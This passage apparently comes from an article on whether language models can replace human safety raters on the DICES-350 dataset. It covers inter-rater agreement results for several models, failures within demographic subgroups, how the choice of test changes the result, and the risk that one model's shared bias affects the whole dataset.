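Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did best. A mixed team that included it had an alpha of 0.22, slightly higher than the human team's. With Gemini-3.7-Flash and the default prompt, alpha fell to 0.06, which implies that this model agreed with a typical rater about as often as expected by chance. The model may rate these conversations poorly. The DICES crowd was also much more lenient than Google's experts, so a model that applied a safety policy strictly could do badly on this test because it agreed with the experts. Omar and colleagues did not compare the models' ratings with the gold labels.

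Passing with the whole pool also doesn't guarantee agreement with every group in it. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna failed in three groups. The human alpha among Latinx raters was 0.25, so a mixed team needed an alpha of about 0.175 to pass, instead of 0.12. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some may be due to chance.

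The choice of test changes the result even more. Two older tests that require the same people to rate every item can also be used on DICES-350. Nine of the 11 models passed the first, which compares the model with each rater in turn. Only two passed the second, which requires mixed teams to agree neither less nor more than human teams.

Even a model that passes can have a large influence on the labels. Two DICES-350 raters agree about 58% of the time. If the same model is the third member of every team, and we ignore "unsure" ratings, its vote decides the other 42% of conversations. Any consistent bias in that model then affects the whole dataset, whereas the biases of many different third raters would partly cancel out.

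The same test could also screen a new human rater, and about 100 items are often enough. But passing justifies replacing only one member of the team. If an evaluator replaced two members with different models that make the same mistakes, the models would agree with each other, and the team's alpha could rise while its labels got worse.
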